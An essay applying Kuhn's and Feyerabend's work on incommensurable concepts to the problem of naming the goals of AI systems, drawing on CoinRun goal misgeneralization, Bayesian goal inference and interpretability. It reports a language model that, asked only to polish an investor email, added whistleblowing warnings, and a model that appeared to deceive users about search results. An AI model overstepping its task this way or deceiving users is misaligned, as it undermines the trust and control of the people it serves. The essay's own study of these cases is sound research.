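# Conceptual change in science as a precedent for naming unfamiliar AI goals

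## Inferring an AI's goal, and where words could fail

Goal attribution means explaining and predicting a system's behavior by saying what it is trying to bring about. People do this with one another all the time. If a man is running along a platform, we assume he is trying to catch the train, so he will probably speed up when the doors start to close. AI safety researchers do the same with trained AI systems, because nobody writes down the goals of such a system. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system scores well, and the developers then have to work out what the system is pursuing, if anything. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems", which are systems that act rather than just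 answer.

Whatever method they use, researchers state their guesses about an AI's goals in words they already have. The history of science gives some reason to wonder whether those words will always be adequate. Chemists needed oxygen, physicists needed entropy and biologists needed the gene before they could explain things that had puzzled them, and each of these was a new concept, not just a new label. A concept here is a way of grouping or measuring things that supports inference and prediction, whether or not it has a word. Describing the goals of AI systems might also require new concepts.

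### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skill carries over to a new situation but the agent uses it to pursue something other than what its trainers intended.

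How often an agent gets the coin is weak evidence here that it is pursuing coins. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a dummy player that only moved and jumped rightward got it in 55.50%. The small difference is plausibly due only to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

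Before the coin moved, three descriptions of the agent's goal predicted the same behavior: "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right". Moving the coin produced strong evidence against "get the coin". To distinguish between the other two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going, which favors "move right". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the basic result and described the goal as reaching the end of the level. Whether that description fits the permeable-wall result depends on what counts as the end. "Get as far as possible from the starting point" fits all the results so far, since the agent always starts on the left.

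The agent's goal could even have been the coin all along, if the agent failed to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar spot. Behavior depends on both goals and beliefs, so an observer can usually keep a favored hypothesis about the goal by changing the beliefs they attribute to the agent.

These candidates all use human words. "Coin", "wall" and "end of the level" come from people who know what a video game is. The network received pixels, and its training rewarded it for picking up on any pattern in them that led to the coin. Nothing guaranteed that the pattern would match an English noun.

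Langosco and colleagues also put the inference in mathematical form. Let R be a candidate goal, written as a rule that scores outcomes (a reward function), and let τ be the path that the agent took. Then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a goal given an agent's path is proportional to how likely the path would be if the agent had that goal, times how plausible the goal was beforehand. The theorem can only rank the goals someone has listed. In the small grid where the team computed these probabilities, they used one candidate goal for each accessible square, so they knew their list was complete. There is no such list for CoinRun, and a goal that nobody thought to include has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of behavior will raise.

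The same limit applies to a more recent method for language models. Many reward functions can explain the same observed behavior, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a distribution over reward functions instead of selecting one. The width of that distribution measures uncertainty among the candidates under consideration, but not the chance that all of them are wrong.

### Motives in current language models

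Observers can make a good first guess at an animal's goal, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. They can then infer what the animal believes from that goal and its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers have no such starting point with language models, and are often unsure of a model's goals and beliefs at the same time.

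*Why did my model do that* (Aditya and Gerson, 2026) investigates the motive behind one behavior of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model. The researchers asked the model to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding warnings to the email. The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, so the material was the trigger. That result doesn't explain why the material mattered to the model, which may have been acting on ethical concern, worry about the law, or a desire to protect the investors, or may have taken the files as an implicit instruction.

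The researchers removed the support for each motive in turn. Taking out the ethical content cut the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate dropped to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. It also depended on the recipient. The model disclosed in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, but in 23% when it went to a regulator and 11% when it went to landlords. Pure ethical concern would not produce this pattern, since a regulator can do more about surveillance than most boards will. Aditya and Gerson conclude that several motives contributed. The percentages also fit a single disposition, for which English has no name, that responds to wrongdoing and to financial exposure in some fixed combination.

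The 2026 post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which an AI's behavior looked sinister but turned out to have a more innocent explanation. It warns that "behavior underdetermines motivation" and that the possible motives may include concepts alien to humans. Its example is a Claude model that appeared to deceive users about search results. The model had treated the results as a prompt injection (an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input), which it had learned in training to ignore. This is a rather weak example of an alien concept, because the term "prompt injection", though recent, was coined by people and can be explained in half a sentence.

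All ten explanations are in more or less ordinary English, which is some evidence that ordinary English is enough. I would not rely on it much, though, because of how such explanations arise.

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of investigation, describes the usual procedure. Researchers form hypotheses by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and then test them by changing the environment. The chain of thought is mostly in a human language, so the hypotheses are too. If the model never put a motive into words, investigators would have to think of it some other way.

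### Goals missing from the list

A list of possible explanations is sometimes complete, but in science it seldom is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates a complete list with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Only four baskets containing both fruits fit, and any further fact shortens the list. Astronomers had no such complete list when they tried to explain Mercury's departure from its predicted orbit. They had explained a similar problem with Uranus by positing an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. For Mercury they posited another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The right explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had yet conceived.

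The philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* builds a general argument from such failures. Scientists often accept a theory by ruling out its rivals, which is safe only if the true theory was among the candidates. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou's 2022 seminar handout, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*). Stanford argues that in the most fundamental areas, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that was later accepted, even when the evidence of the day supported it about as well as the one they held. Today's scientists are therefore probably missing alternatives too, and by the same reasoning an AI's true goal may be absent from any list that researchers draw up. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of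 Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that Stanford gives no evidence that such alternatives are likely for the theories scientists accept now. That objection defends mature theories better than it defends goal attribution, which is young and has no settled method. However, AI researchers can create new tests whenever they like, for example by building a new CoinRun level, while astronomers studying Mercury could only observe it.

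### Four ways words could fail

A goal can be missing from the list for trivial or deep reasons, and we need three more terms to tell these apart. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. On the training levels, "moments when the character reaches the coin" and "moments when the character reaches the far right" had the same extension, although the concepts differ. Reference is the relation between a term and what it picks out in the world. A term can refer to something before anyone can describe it well. For example, "whatever the CoinRun agent is after" refers to something as long as the agent is after something. A taxonomy is a theory's system for sorting its objects into kinds. Cooks classify tomatoes as vegetables, while botanists classify them as fruit.

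The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an agent's goals depend on its model of the world. A machine that maximizes paperclips needs some representation of paperclips. If its representations are unfamiliar, its goals may be too.

In the mildest case, there is no short word for a goal but a long description works. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent only for opening chests, and when keys became plentiful its goal seemed to be to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests", for which English has no verb. Much longer descriptions can still be useful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred maze agents to seek objects of a given color and shape, then had each agent choose between two objects at a time from a set of 24. They summarized an agent's preferences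 as one score per object, with the chance of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between the two scores. These 24 numbers are a clumsy name for a goal, but they are easy to understand, and they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit them.

In other cases, people lack the concept itself but can learn it. Someone who has never seen chess cannot say why a player gives up a pawn, but can after learning the game. This case is hard to separate from a missing word, since the rules of chess are a long description in ordinary words. But a newcomer has to get used to seeing the board in terms of pawns before that description helps much with prediction. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep roughly human concepts of dogs and chairs, and will depart from human concepts mainly in theoretical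 physics, mathematics and specialized domains like chess. If so, the goals furthest from everyday life would be the hardest to name.

A deeper problem arises if the system's categories differ from ours. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it took the gem 89% of the time, grouping by color where a person might have grouped by shape. This is a mild case, because "yellow thing" still describes what the agent favored. Brown and Young, by contrast, found that shape usually counted for more than color in their agents, and that training on one feature could change how much an agent valued another. An agent could conceivably favor objects that share no feature used in any human taxonomy. Each English term would then cover part of the goal and many things outside it. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend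 described a similar mismatch between some pairs of scientific theories, which they called incommensurable because the central terms of one can't be defined in the vocabulary of the other.

Finally, "goal" may be the wrong sort of description. The CoinRun network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The first went straight through the permeable wall, while the second gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the network as a whole may not have a single goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises a similar worry about language models, in which one circuit might drive a behavior while another represents a negative judgment of it. The post avoids this problem by defining motivations as simple, easy-to-describe factors that help explain behavior across many contexts. That definition is sensible for practical work, but it excludes any factor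 that is hard to describe in present vocabulary.

Some evidence suggests that mental vocabulary may be of some use here. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicted them well enough to be useful. However, they tested beliefs, and a system could have fairly stable beliefs without stable goals.

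These cases call for different remedies, and we can't tell which one applies by watching an agent run to the right. Kuhn and Feyerabend, writing about science rather than machines, held that some new concepts can't be defined in the old vocabulary, so people have to learn them from within the new one. Defenders of existing concepts think that a long enough description in familiar words can express the goals AI systems are likely to have. Advocates of new words want to coin terms for concepts that machines use and people lack. Critics of goal attribution doubt that these systems have goals in the relevant sense. If the critics are right, a better vocabulary for goals would only make the mistaken attribution more precise.

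## Kuhn and Feyerabend on concepts that cannot be translated

Kuhn and Feyerabend both first used the word "incommensurable" in print in 1962, and both took it from mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into each. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Likewise, neither philosopher meant that incommensurable theories cannot be compared, although many critics read them that way.

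According to Kuhn (1983), looking back after twenty years in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he and Feyerabend had both argued that words such as "force" and "mass" often change their meaning when the theory changes, and that some terms of one theory then cannot be defined in the other's terms. He added that he had used the word "incommensurability" more broadly than Feyerabend, who had made more sweeping claims with it. Feyerabend's thesis is mainly about logic, while Kuhn's became one about classification.

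### Feyerabend on impetus and momentum

Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) attacks a popular view, held by Ernest Nagel, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, that a new theory explains an older one when the older laws can be deduced from it. Deduction only works if words keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money. So the older laws can be deduced from Newton's only if "force" means the same in both.

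Feyerabend's main counterexample comes from medieval physics. Aristotle's followers thought that every motion needs something to keep it going, as a horse keeps a cart going. This made it hard to explain why a thrown stone keeps flying after it leaves the hand. Some medieval thinkers answered that the hand gives the stone an inner moving force, called impetus, which the air and the stone's weight gradually use up. In empty space nothing would use it up, so the stone would keep moving at constant speed. Newton's first law gives the same prediction.

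Newton's physics has no concept equivalent to impetus. Momentum is mass times velocity, which is also how some people had proposed to measure impetus, but impetus pushes the stone along, whereas momentum is a result of the stone's motion. Impetus isn't a Newtonian force either. By Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration, so the force on a stone moving at constant velocity is zero, but under the impetus theory it should be positive. The remaining option is to keep both concepts and propose, as a fact about nature, that wherever there is momentum there is an equal amount of impetus. A believer in impetus could accept that, but a Newtonian could not, because in Newton's physics nothing is pushing the stone.

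According to Feyerabend, all three attempts fail for the same reason. The concept of impetus depends on the principle that motion needs a mover, which Newton's physics contradicts. Feyerabend called two theories incommensurable when their main terms depend on incompatible principles in this way. The terms of one theory then cannot be defined in the terms of the other, and no true empirical statement connects them. Predictions from one theory neither follow from nor contradict predictions from the other, even when they use the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* illustrates this with the sentence "The ball fell down". To an Aristotelian, it means that the ball's impetus pushed it toward its natural place. To a Newtonian, it means that gravity pulled the ball toward the earth's center of mass.

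Feyerabend made the same claim about temperature and entropy in two theories of heat, and about mass. In classical physics, mass is a property of the body alone, but he argued that in relativity it also depends on the coordinate system used to describe the body. The measured values agree at low speeds, but defining the classical concept exactly in relativistic terms would require assuming that light travels infinitely fast. This example is now less convincing than impetus, because most physicists now use "mass" for a quantity that doesn't depend on the body's motion.

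He thought everyday words contain theoretical assumptions too. People once used "down" for a single direction that was the same everywhere in space, so some of them objected that people on the far side of a round earth would fall off. Newton's space has no special direction, so anyone who accepts his physics has to use "down" for a direction toward some center, such as the earth's. People seldom if ever stated the old assumption, which showed only in the arguments they made with the word.

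Feyerabend thought new theories were best when they were incommensurable with the old ones, and that scientists should then drop the old vocabulary altogether, even in reporting observations.

### Kuhn's narrower thesis

Kuhn came to the idea by reading Aristotle. As a graduate student in physics in the 1940s, he found passages on motion that seemed too absurd for such an able thinker. They made sense once he realized that the Greek word translated as "motion" covers any change from one state to another, including growth and decay as well as a stone's change of place.

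In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "incommensurable" for nearly everything that separates scientists on either side of a revolution. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many scientists at first rejected Newton's physics because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, and after it won, physicists stopped treating that as a proper question until general relativity answered it. They also use different concepts and see different things when they look at the same object. A Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a stone that tended to fall but was held back. Kuhn even wrote that the two groups "practice their trades in different worlds". Sankey (2006) points out in *Incommensurability* that Feyerabend's definition concerned only meaning, so Kuhn's term covered much more.

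Kuhn spent the next three decades narrowing the idea. By 1990, in *The Road Since Structure*, he described it as "a sort of untranslatability" confined to the places where two communities classify things differently. The communities still share most of their vocabulary. TheGIVEN difficulty lies with kind terms, which name kinds of things and in English mostly take "a" or "an", such as "a planet" or "a dog".

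Kuhn held that kind terms obey a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" can both apply to the same animal because all dogs are mammals, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. If people found an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redesign that part of their taxonomy rather than just add a third word. Kuhn's more realistic example is the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young. Zoologists call it a mammal, but its discovery somewhat changed what being a mammal means.

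### "Planets orbit the sun"

In Ptolemy's astronomy, seven planets went around the earth: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the sun and the moon from the list and added the earth, which left six. The two lists share five bodies, but neither list contains the other.

If a follower of Ptolemy hears that planets orbit the sun and takes "planets" in the usual sense, the statement is incoherent, which is worse than being false. The sun is a planet in that sense, so it would have to orbit itself. The earth isn't one, so the statement leaves out what Copernicus most wanted to assert about it.

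Our astronomer could not solve this by keeping "planet" and adding a second word, say "planet-C", for the kind Copernicus had in mind. Mars would then belong to both kinds, though neither contains the other, which breaks the no-overlap principle. The overlap matters because kind terms come with expectations about how their members behave. A person who used both words in earnest would have to expect Mars to circle the earth as a planet and the sun as a planet-C. The astronomer has to break up the old kind instead, classing the sun with the stars, finding another place for the moon, and counting the earth as a planet.

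The no-overlap principle is too strict as a general rule about nouns. Some cats are pets, some are not, and many pets are not cats, but this overlap causes no problems because "pet" and "cat" don't support conflicting predictions about the same animal. The principle is much more plausible for words that people use to state scientific laws.

Even with the old vocabulary, a follower of Ptolemy could say "Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go around the sun", and then deny it. That sentence names the right bodies but doesn't convey what kind of body they are. When William Herschel found Uranus in 1781, astronomers who had the Copernican concept could call it a planet and know roughly how it would move, which they could not have learned from the list. Kuhn makes a similar point with an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, but none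 matches "mat". Whenever it is true that the cat sat on the mat, some French sentence describes the scene, but no single French sentence fits all those scenes and no others.

A follower of Ptolemy could add "and anything else that moves as they do" to the list, and it isn't obvious how much would still be missing. So the planet example is better evidence that two sets of kinds can conflict than that a long description can't convey some concepts.

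### Force, mass and weight

Some scientific terms are harder to replace because people can't learn them one at a time. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn uses Newtonian mechanics as an example. Students first need some vocabulary, including words for bodies, places and speeds. Definitions hardly help them learn the rest. They learn "force", "mass" and "weight" from examples a teacher picks out and from laws that contain those same words.

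Newton's concept of force is counterintuitive. Children, like Aristotle, think a thrown ball moves because of a force, while a falling stone or a spinning top moves by itself. In Newton's physics all three involve forces, and the only force-free motion is in a straight line at constant speed. Nobody can see a perfect example on earth, although Kuhn remembered a teacher approximating one by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Most students therefore have to learn what counts as a force from Newton's first law, which describes how a body moves when no force acts on it. They measure forces with a spring balance, which depends on two more laws. By Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and by Newton's third law, the spring's pull equals the pull of the weight.

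Students can then learn "mass" in either of two ways. A teacher can begin with the second law, F = ma, so that a body's mass is the force on it divided by its acceleration. Students can then discover by experiment that the attraction between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses. Or the teacher can begin with gravity and use the attraction to measure mass, and students then discover F = ma by experiment. Either way, weight is a relation between a body and whatever attracts it, so a spring balance gives a lower reading on the moon than on earth, while a pan balance, which compares masses, gives the same reading in both places.

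Whichever law a physicist learns first partly fixes what "mass" means, so it is hard to give up. Kuhn imagines that some physicists have learned F = ma first and others the law of gravity first. The two groups talk to each other without difficulty for years. Then astronomers find that the moon's orbit doesn't fit the theory. Each group is free to revise only the law it learned second. If neither revision works, both laws have to change together, and the physicists' vocabulary changes along with their theory. Kuhn thought this happened when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's. Some of Einstein's equations look like corrected versions of Newton's, but several of the symbols stand for different things.

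Real students learn partly by both routes, so the imaginary split makes their language seem more rigid than it is. The example still explains why adding a single word often fails. A medieval physicist who borrowed the word "mass" without the laws would have no way to measure mass and little use for the word.

### Translating a theory and learning its language

Kuhn argued in 1983 that historians can understand old scientific statements even if they can't translate them, because interpretation is different from translation. A translator, in his strict sense, uses a manual that matches each string of words in one language with a string in the other that can replace it without turning a truth into a falsehood. An interpreter starts with only one of the two languages and has to work out what puzzling sentences in the other mean. The American philosopher Quine had imagined a linguist doing this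 among people whose language no outsider speaks, and had called the work "radical translation". Kuhn thought the name was wrong because the linguist is learning a language. As he later restated the point, being able to learn a language doesn't guarantee being able to translate into or out of it.

Kuhn had earlier described historians as translators of a special sort, but he now considered a historian who has mastered Aristotle's physics to be bilingual. The philosopher Donald Davidson had objected that Kuhn explains supposedly untranslatable ideas in ordinary modern English. Kuhn could now answer that a reader can learn a few foreign terms from such an explanation even if no English phrase can replace them in every context.

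A bilingual speaker must always remember which language is in use. A historian can bring "impetus" into modern English and be understood, but only in passages that are clearly about medieval physics. An engineer should not use it in a calculation. Kuhn compared such borrowed words to "grue", a color word that philosophers invented for a puzzle about induction and that nobody uses to predict the color of emeralds. Feyerabend had set a similar limit in 1962. He allowed that one person may use concepts from incommensurable theories on different occasions, but not in the same argument, because their principles contradict each other.

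Kuhn also thought that two vocabularies always have a great deal in common. If they didn't, a newcomer would have nowhere to start.

### Comparing incommensurable theories

The most common charge against Kuhn and Feyerabend is that their incommensurability thesis makes scientific progress a matter of taste. Feyerabend invited this charge by writing that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise". Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, calls one version the rivalry objection. Two theories are rivals only if they disagree about something. If no statement of one contradicts any statement of the other, they aren't rivals, and nobody has to choose between them.

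Feyerabend's reply draws on a case in which scientists did choose. The second law of thermodynamics, in its original strict form, rules out a machine that keeps itself moving just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A tiny particle in still water is in effect such a machine, because the water's heat keeps it jittering endlessly. Scientists had watched this jittering, called Brownian motion, since the 1820s. To show directly that it broke the law, they would have had to follow a particle's exact path, add up the energy it gained and the energy it spent against the water's resistance, and show that the water had lost precisely that much heat. Feyerabend points out that they could not make such measurements. With only the old theory to go on, physicists would probably never have learned that Brownian motion refuted it.

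They learned it from a rival theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules. Einstein used it in 1905 to calculate how far the particles should wander:

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

Here ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance that particles drift along one direction in time t, and D is a number that depends on the temperature, the viscosity of the liquid and the size of the particles. Observers can check this by noting where each particle is at regular intervals, without tracking every twitch. The physicist Jean Perrin did so, and his results agreed with Einstein's prediction. The strict second law was refuted because its rival had led physicists to a measurement they could make.

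This is a good argument for keeping rival theories around, but it doesn't fully answer the rivalry objection. When Feyerabend introduces the example, he calls the two theories inconsistent, and inconsistency is a logical relation. He argues only later in the essay that their concepts are incommensurable. In the final pages, he addresses the difficulty by proposing to judge predictions by behavior. If a robot with no senses, built with a theory and the facts about some starting situation, acts just as trained observers would, the theory predicts well in that domain. "All it involves is agreement of behavior", he writes, so nobody has to settle what the words mean. Perrin's supporters and opponents could mark the same dots on the same sheet of paper, whatever each of them meant by "temperature". Feyerabend admits that this standard is somewhat arbitrary, because the observers' behavior also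 depends on the theories they believe.

Sankey notes that Kuhn's later version can answer the objection more easily because only some of the terms change meaning. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could agree on where Mars was in the sky at midnight, and on whose tables had predicted its position more accurately, without agreeing on what a planet is. Other philosophers reply that words with different meanings can still refer to the same thing, so the two sides can disagree about it.

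### An AI whose kinds conflict with ours

Both philosophers wrote about scientific theories, so applying their work to the goals of AI systems extends it. Feyerabend restricted his thesis to very general theories and set aside claims like "all ravens are black", which people test by looking at ravens. "This agent moves right" is closer to the claim about ravens. But he also applied his argument to mental words. He suspected that "pain" and "sensation" carry false assumptions, and hoped that physical descriptions of the nervous system would replace those assumptions. Kuhn's later account is easier to extend, because he thought that taxonomies are older than language and that animals have them. A trained network may have one too, at least in the sense that it treats some inputs alike and others differently.

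If the extension is sound, describing an unfamiliar goal could require us to give up an existing description as well as add a new word. Sometimes adding a word is enough. We could coin a verb for what the key-collecting agent does and leave the rest of English alone. But suppose that an assistant, trained on its users' approval, has a category that includes most of what we call help and some of what we call flattery, but excludes any help the user would resent. We might name this category and say that the assistant pursues it. The overlap with "help" would be harmless in itself, like the overlap between cats and pets. The conflict would come from the predictions. If the assistant is trying to help, it should warn a user about an embarrassing mistake, but if it is pursuing the new category, it should often keep quiet. Adopting the new word would therefore mean no longer describing this assistant's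 goal as "help". The example is mild, since a few lines of English were enough to describe the category.

The conflict could also lie in the words around the goal. "Want" and "believe" are like "mass" and "force" in that we learn them together and connect them by a rough law, which is that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Suppose some network used the same internal state for both jobs, registering what is there and driving the response to it. Even if we coined a new noun to complete "the agent wants...", the verb would still imply that law, much as "impetus" implied that motion needs a mover. Researchers would then have to replace several words at once and learn the new ones from many examples, as students do in mechanics.

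The students in Kuhn's account learned from a teacher who already knew how to use the words, but people who want to learn a network's categories have no such teacher and must rely on its behavior and whatever they can find out about its internal workings. They would probably have more in common with a language model trained on human writing than with an agent trained only on the pixels of a video game.

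## The case that existing concepts are enough

If people share most of their concepts with any AI system that has goals, they should be able to state those goals in words they already have. There are two independent reasons to expect this overlap in concepts. Donald Davidson argued that we can't recognize something as a mind unless we can interpret most of it in our own terms. Machine learning researchers have found that networks trained in different ways come to treat many of the same things as similar, often in ways that people would recognize.

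### Davidson's argument

Davidson's 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* attacks the view that people could think with radically different sets of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He counted Kuhn and Feyerabend among its supporters. On that view, a scheme organizes experience, and two schemes differ when nobody can translate between the languages that express them.

Before asking what concepts someone's noises express, we have to decide whether those noises are speech. Melogno (2020), in *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad*, illustrates this with a Spanish speaker listening to a speaker of Hopi, a Native American language. The listener could reasonably doubt that Hopi was a language if they could translate none of it, and to recognize it as one they must already have translated a little, for instance by taking one sound as a greeting.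 So any evidence that a language was wholly untranslatable would also be evidence that it wasn't a language.

Davidson rejects the idea that an untranslatable language might be a different way of organizing the same experience. He argues that we can only organize something that has parts, as a librarian organizes the books on a shelf. If the speakers of two languages organize the same parts, such as the same stars, both languages can refer to those parts, and translation can start there.

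That argument deals with languages we can't translate at all. For partial failures of translation, Davidson relies on the principle of charity. An interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes, and needs each to work out the other. The interpreter can begin only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. If a man standing in the rain keeps repeating a word, we guess that it means "rain" because we assume he is right about the weather. Charity in this sense is necessary for interpreting anyone, rather than a kindness to the speaker.

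Charity also makes it harder to distinguish different concepts from different beliefs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made a similar argument, pointed out that two centuries ago people's concept of a plant didn't include photosynthesis, and three centuries ago "planet" didn't cover Uranus or Neptune. We still translate the old words as "plant" and "planet", and say people knew less then. Davidson thought no evidence could force us to say instead that they had different concepts.

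### Interpreting an AI

Davidson was writing about speakers and their beliefs, but his argument extends fairly naturally to goals. As with the CoinRun agent, behavior depends on goals and beliefs together, so an interpreter has to make assumptions about one to infer the other. Charity means assuming that the system is mostly right about its surroundings, and then asking what goal would make its actions sensible. Interpretationists go further and hold that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in a way that such an interpretation makes sense of. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this approach to what ChatGPT wants. If interpretationism is right, a system whose behavior made no sense under any goal would have no goal at all, rather than an alien one.

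Whether interpretationism rules out goals that need new concepts depends on who is interpreting. It rules them out if "any goal" means any goal that someone can state in present-day English. But there is little reason for that limit, because interpretationists tie a system's goals to whatever best explains its behavior, and the best explanation could use a concept that nobody has yet. Grammar doesn't impose the limit, since "ChatGPT wants..." could be completed with a formula instead of an English phrase, or with a list like the 24 preference scores that Brown and Young gave each of their maze agents.

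Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this more liberal view. He wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief and desire toward something that can be true or false. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. As a long-term aim, Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second program would list an AI's attitudes as they arise. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

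The philosopher David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974, when he imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from a complete physical description of him. Each entry gave a time, a degree of belief or desire, and a sentence in our language or Karl's. Lewis, like Davidson, assumed that human sentences can give the content of a belief or desire. Chalmers doesn't assume this, and his entries don't require a sentence. He thinks researchers should be open to propositions that neither language can express, and that they may need new notation to record them. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate without being anything like a sentence.

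AI researchers also have more evidence than Davidson's interpreter, who could use only behavior. They can inspect and alter a network's internal states. According to Chalmers, most theories of what a mental state represents appeal to information, to use, or to both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when cats are present. The system uses it to represent cats if the state drives behavior directed at cats. Neither test requires a word for what is represented, so a state could reliably track some pattern in the world, and drive behavior that produced more of it, before anyone had named the pattern. That would be evidence of a goal we couldn't yet express, and Davidson's argument from evidence seemed to rule out such evidence.

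In practice, researchers often use methods that favor concepts they already have. To train a probe, a small program that reads a proposition off a network's activity, they need examples labeled true or false, so the probe can only find propositions they have already put into words. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, don't need labels in advance. In a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues that Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder found 34 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of them seemed interpretable when Claude was used to interpret them. Some of the rest may correspond to concepts people lack, but others may be by-products of the method. Chalmers adds that it isn't obvious whether the method picks up goals at all.

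### How much of Davidson's argument survives

Kuhn replied to Davidson that we can learn a language without being able to translate it, and that translation between theories fails only for small groups of terms. According to *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend*, this limited failure weakens the objection about evidence, because the untranslatable terms belong to a language we otherwise understand. Nobody doubts that medieval physicists were using language when they wrote about impetus, since the word appears among thousands of others we can translate.

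Davidson could answer that "impetus" is now part of English, since historians have taught us how to use it. He would be right in a sense, but the case for existing concepts needs the stronger claim that the language we have now is enough. If "our language" includes every word we could ever learn, we can state any learnable goal in it, even one that took a conceptual revolution to describe.

Davidson's argument is still useful because we would have no reason to attribute goals to a system without some common ground, if only about where objects are and which way they are moving. Anyone who claims that an AI has a goal beyond our concepts should check whether an ordinary goal and an unusual belief would explain its behavior just as well, as they did for the Claude model that mistook search results for a prompt injection. But the argument doesn't establish how much of an AI's conceptual vocabulary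 we would be unable to translate, and even a tiny untranslatable part could include the goal.

### Natural abstractions

How much resists translation depends on how AI systems come to group things, which is an empirical question. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will arrive at much the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. For example, treating a tree's trunk and branches as one thing helps with predicting what will happen in a forest, because the parts grow, sway and burn together. Grouping half of one tree with half of the next would make most predictions harder. So a network trained to predict events in forests should come to represent trees, even if no one teaches it the word.

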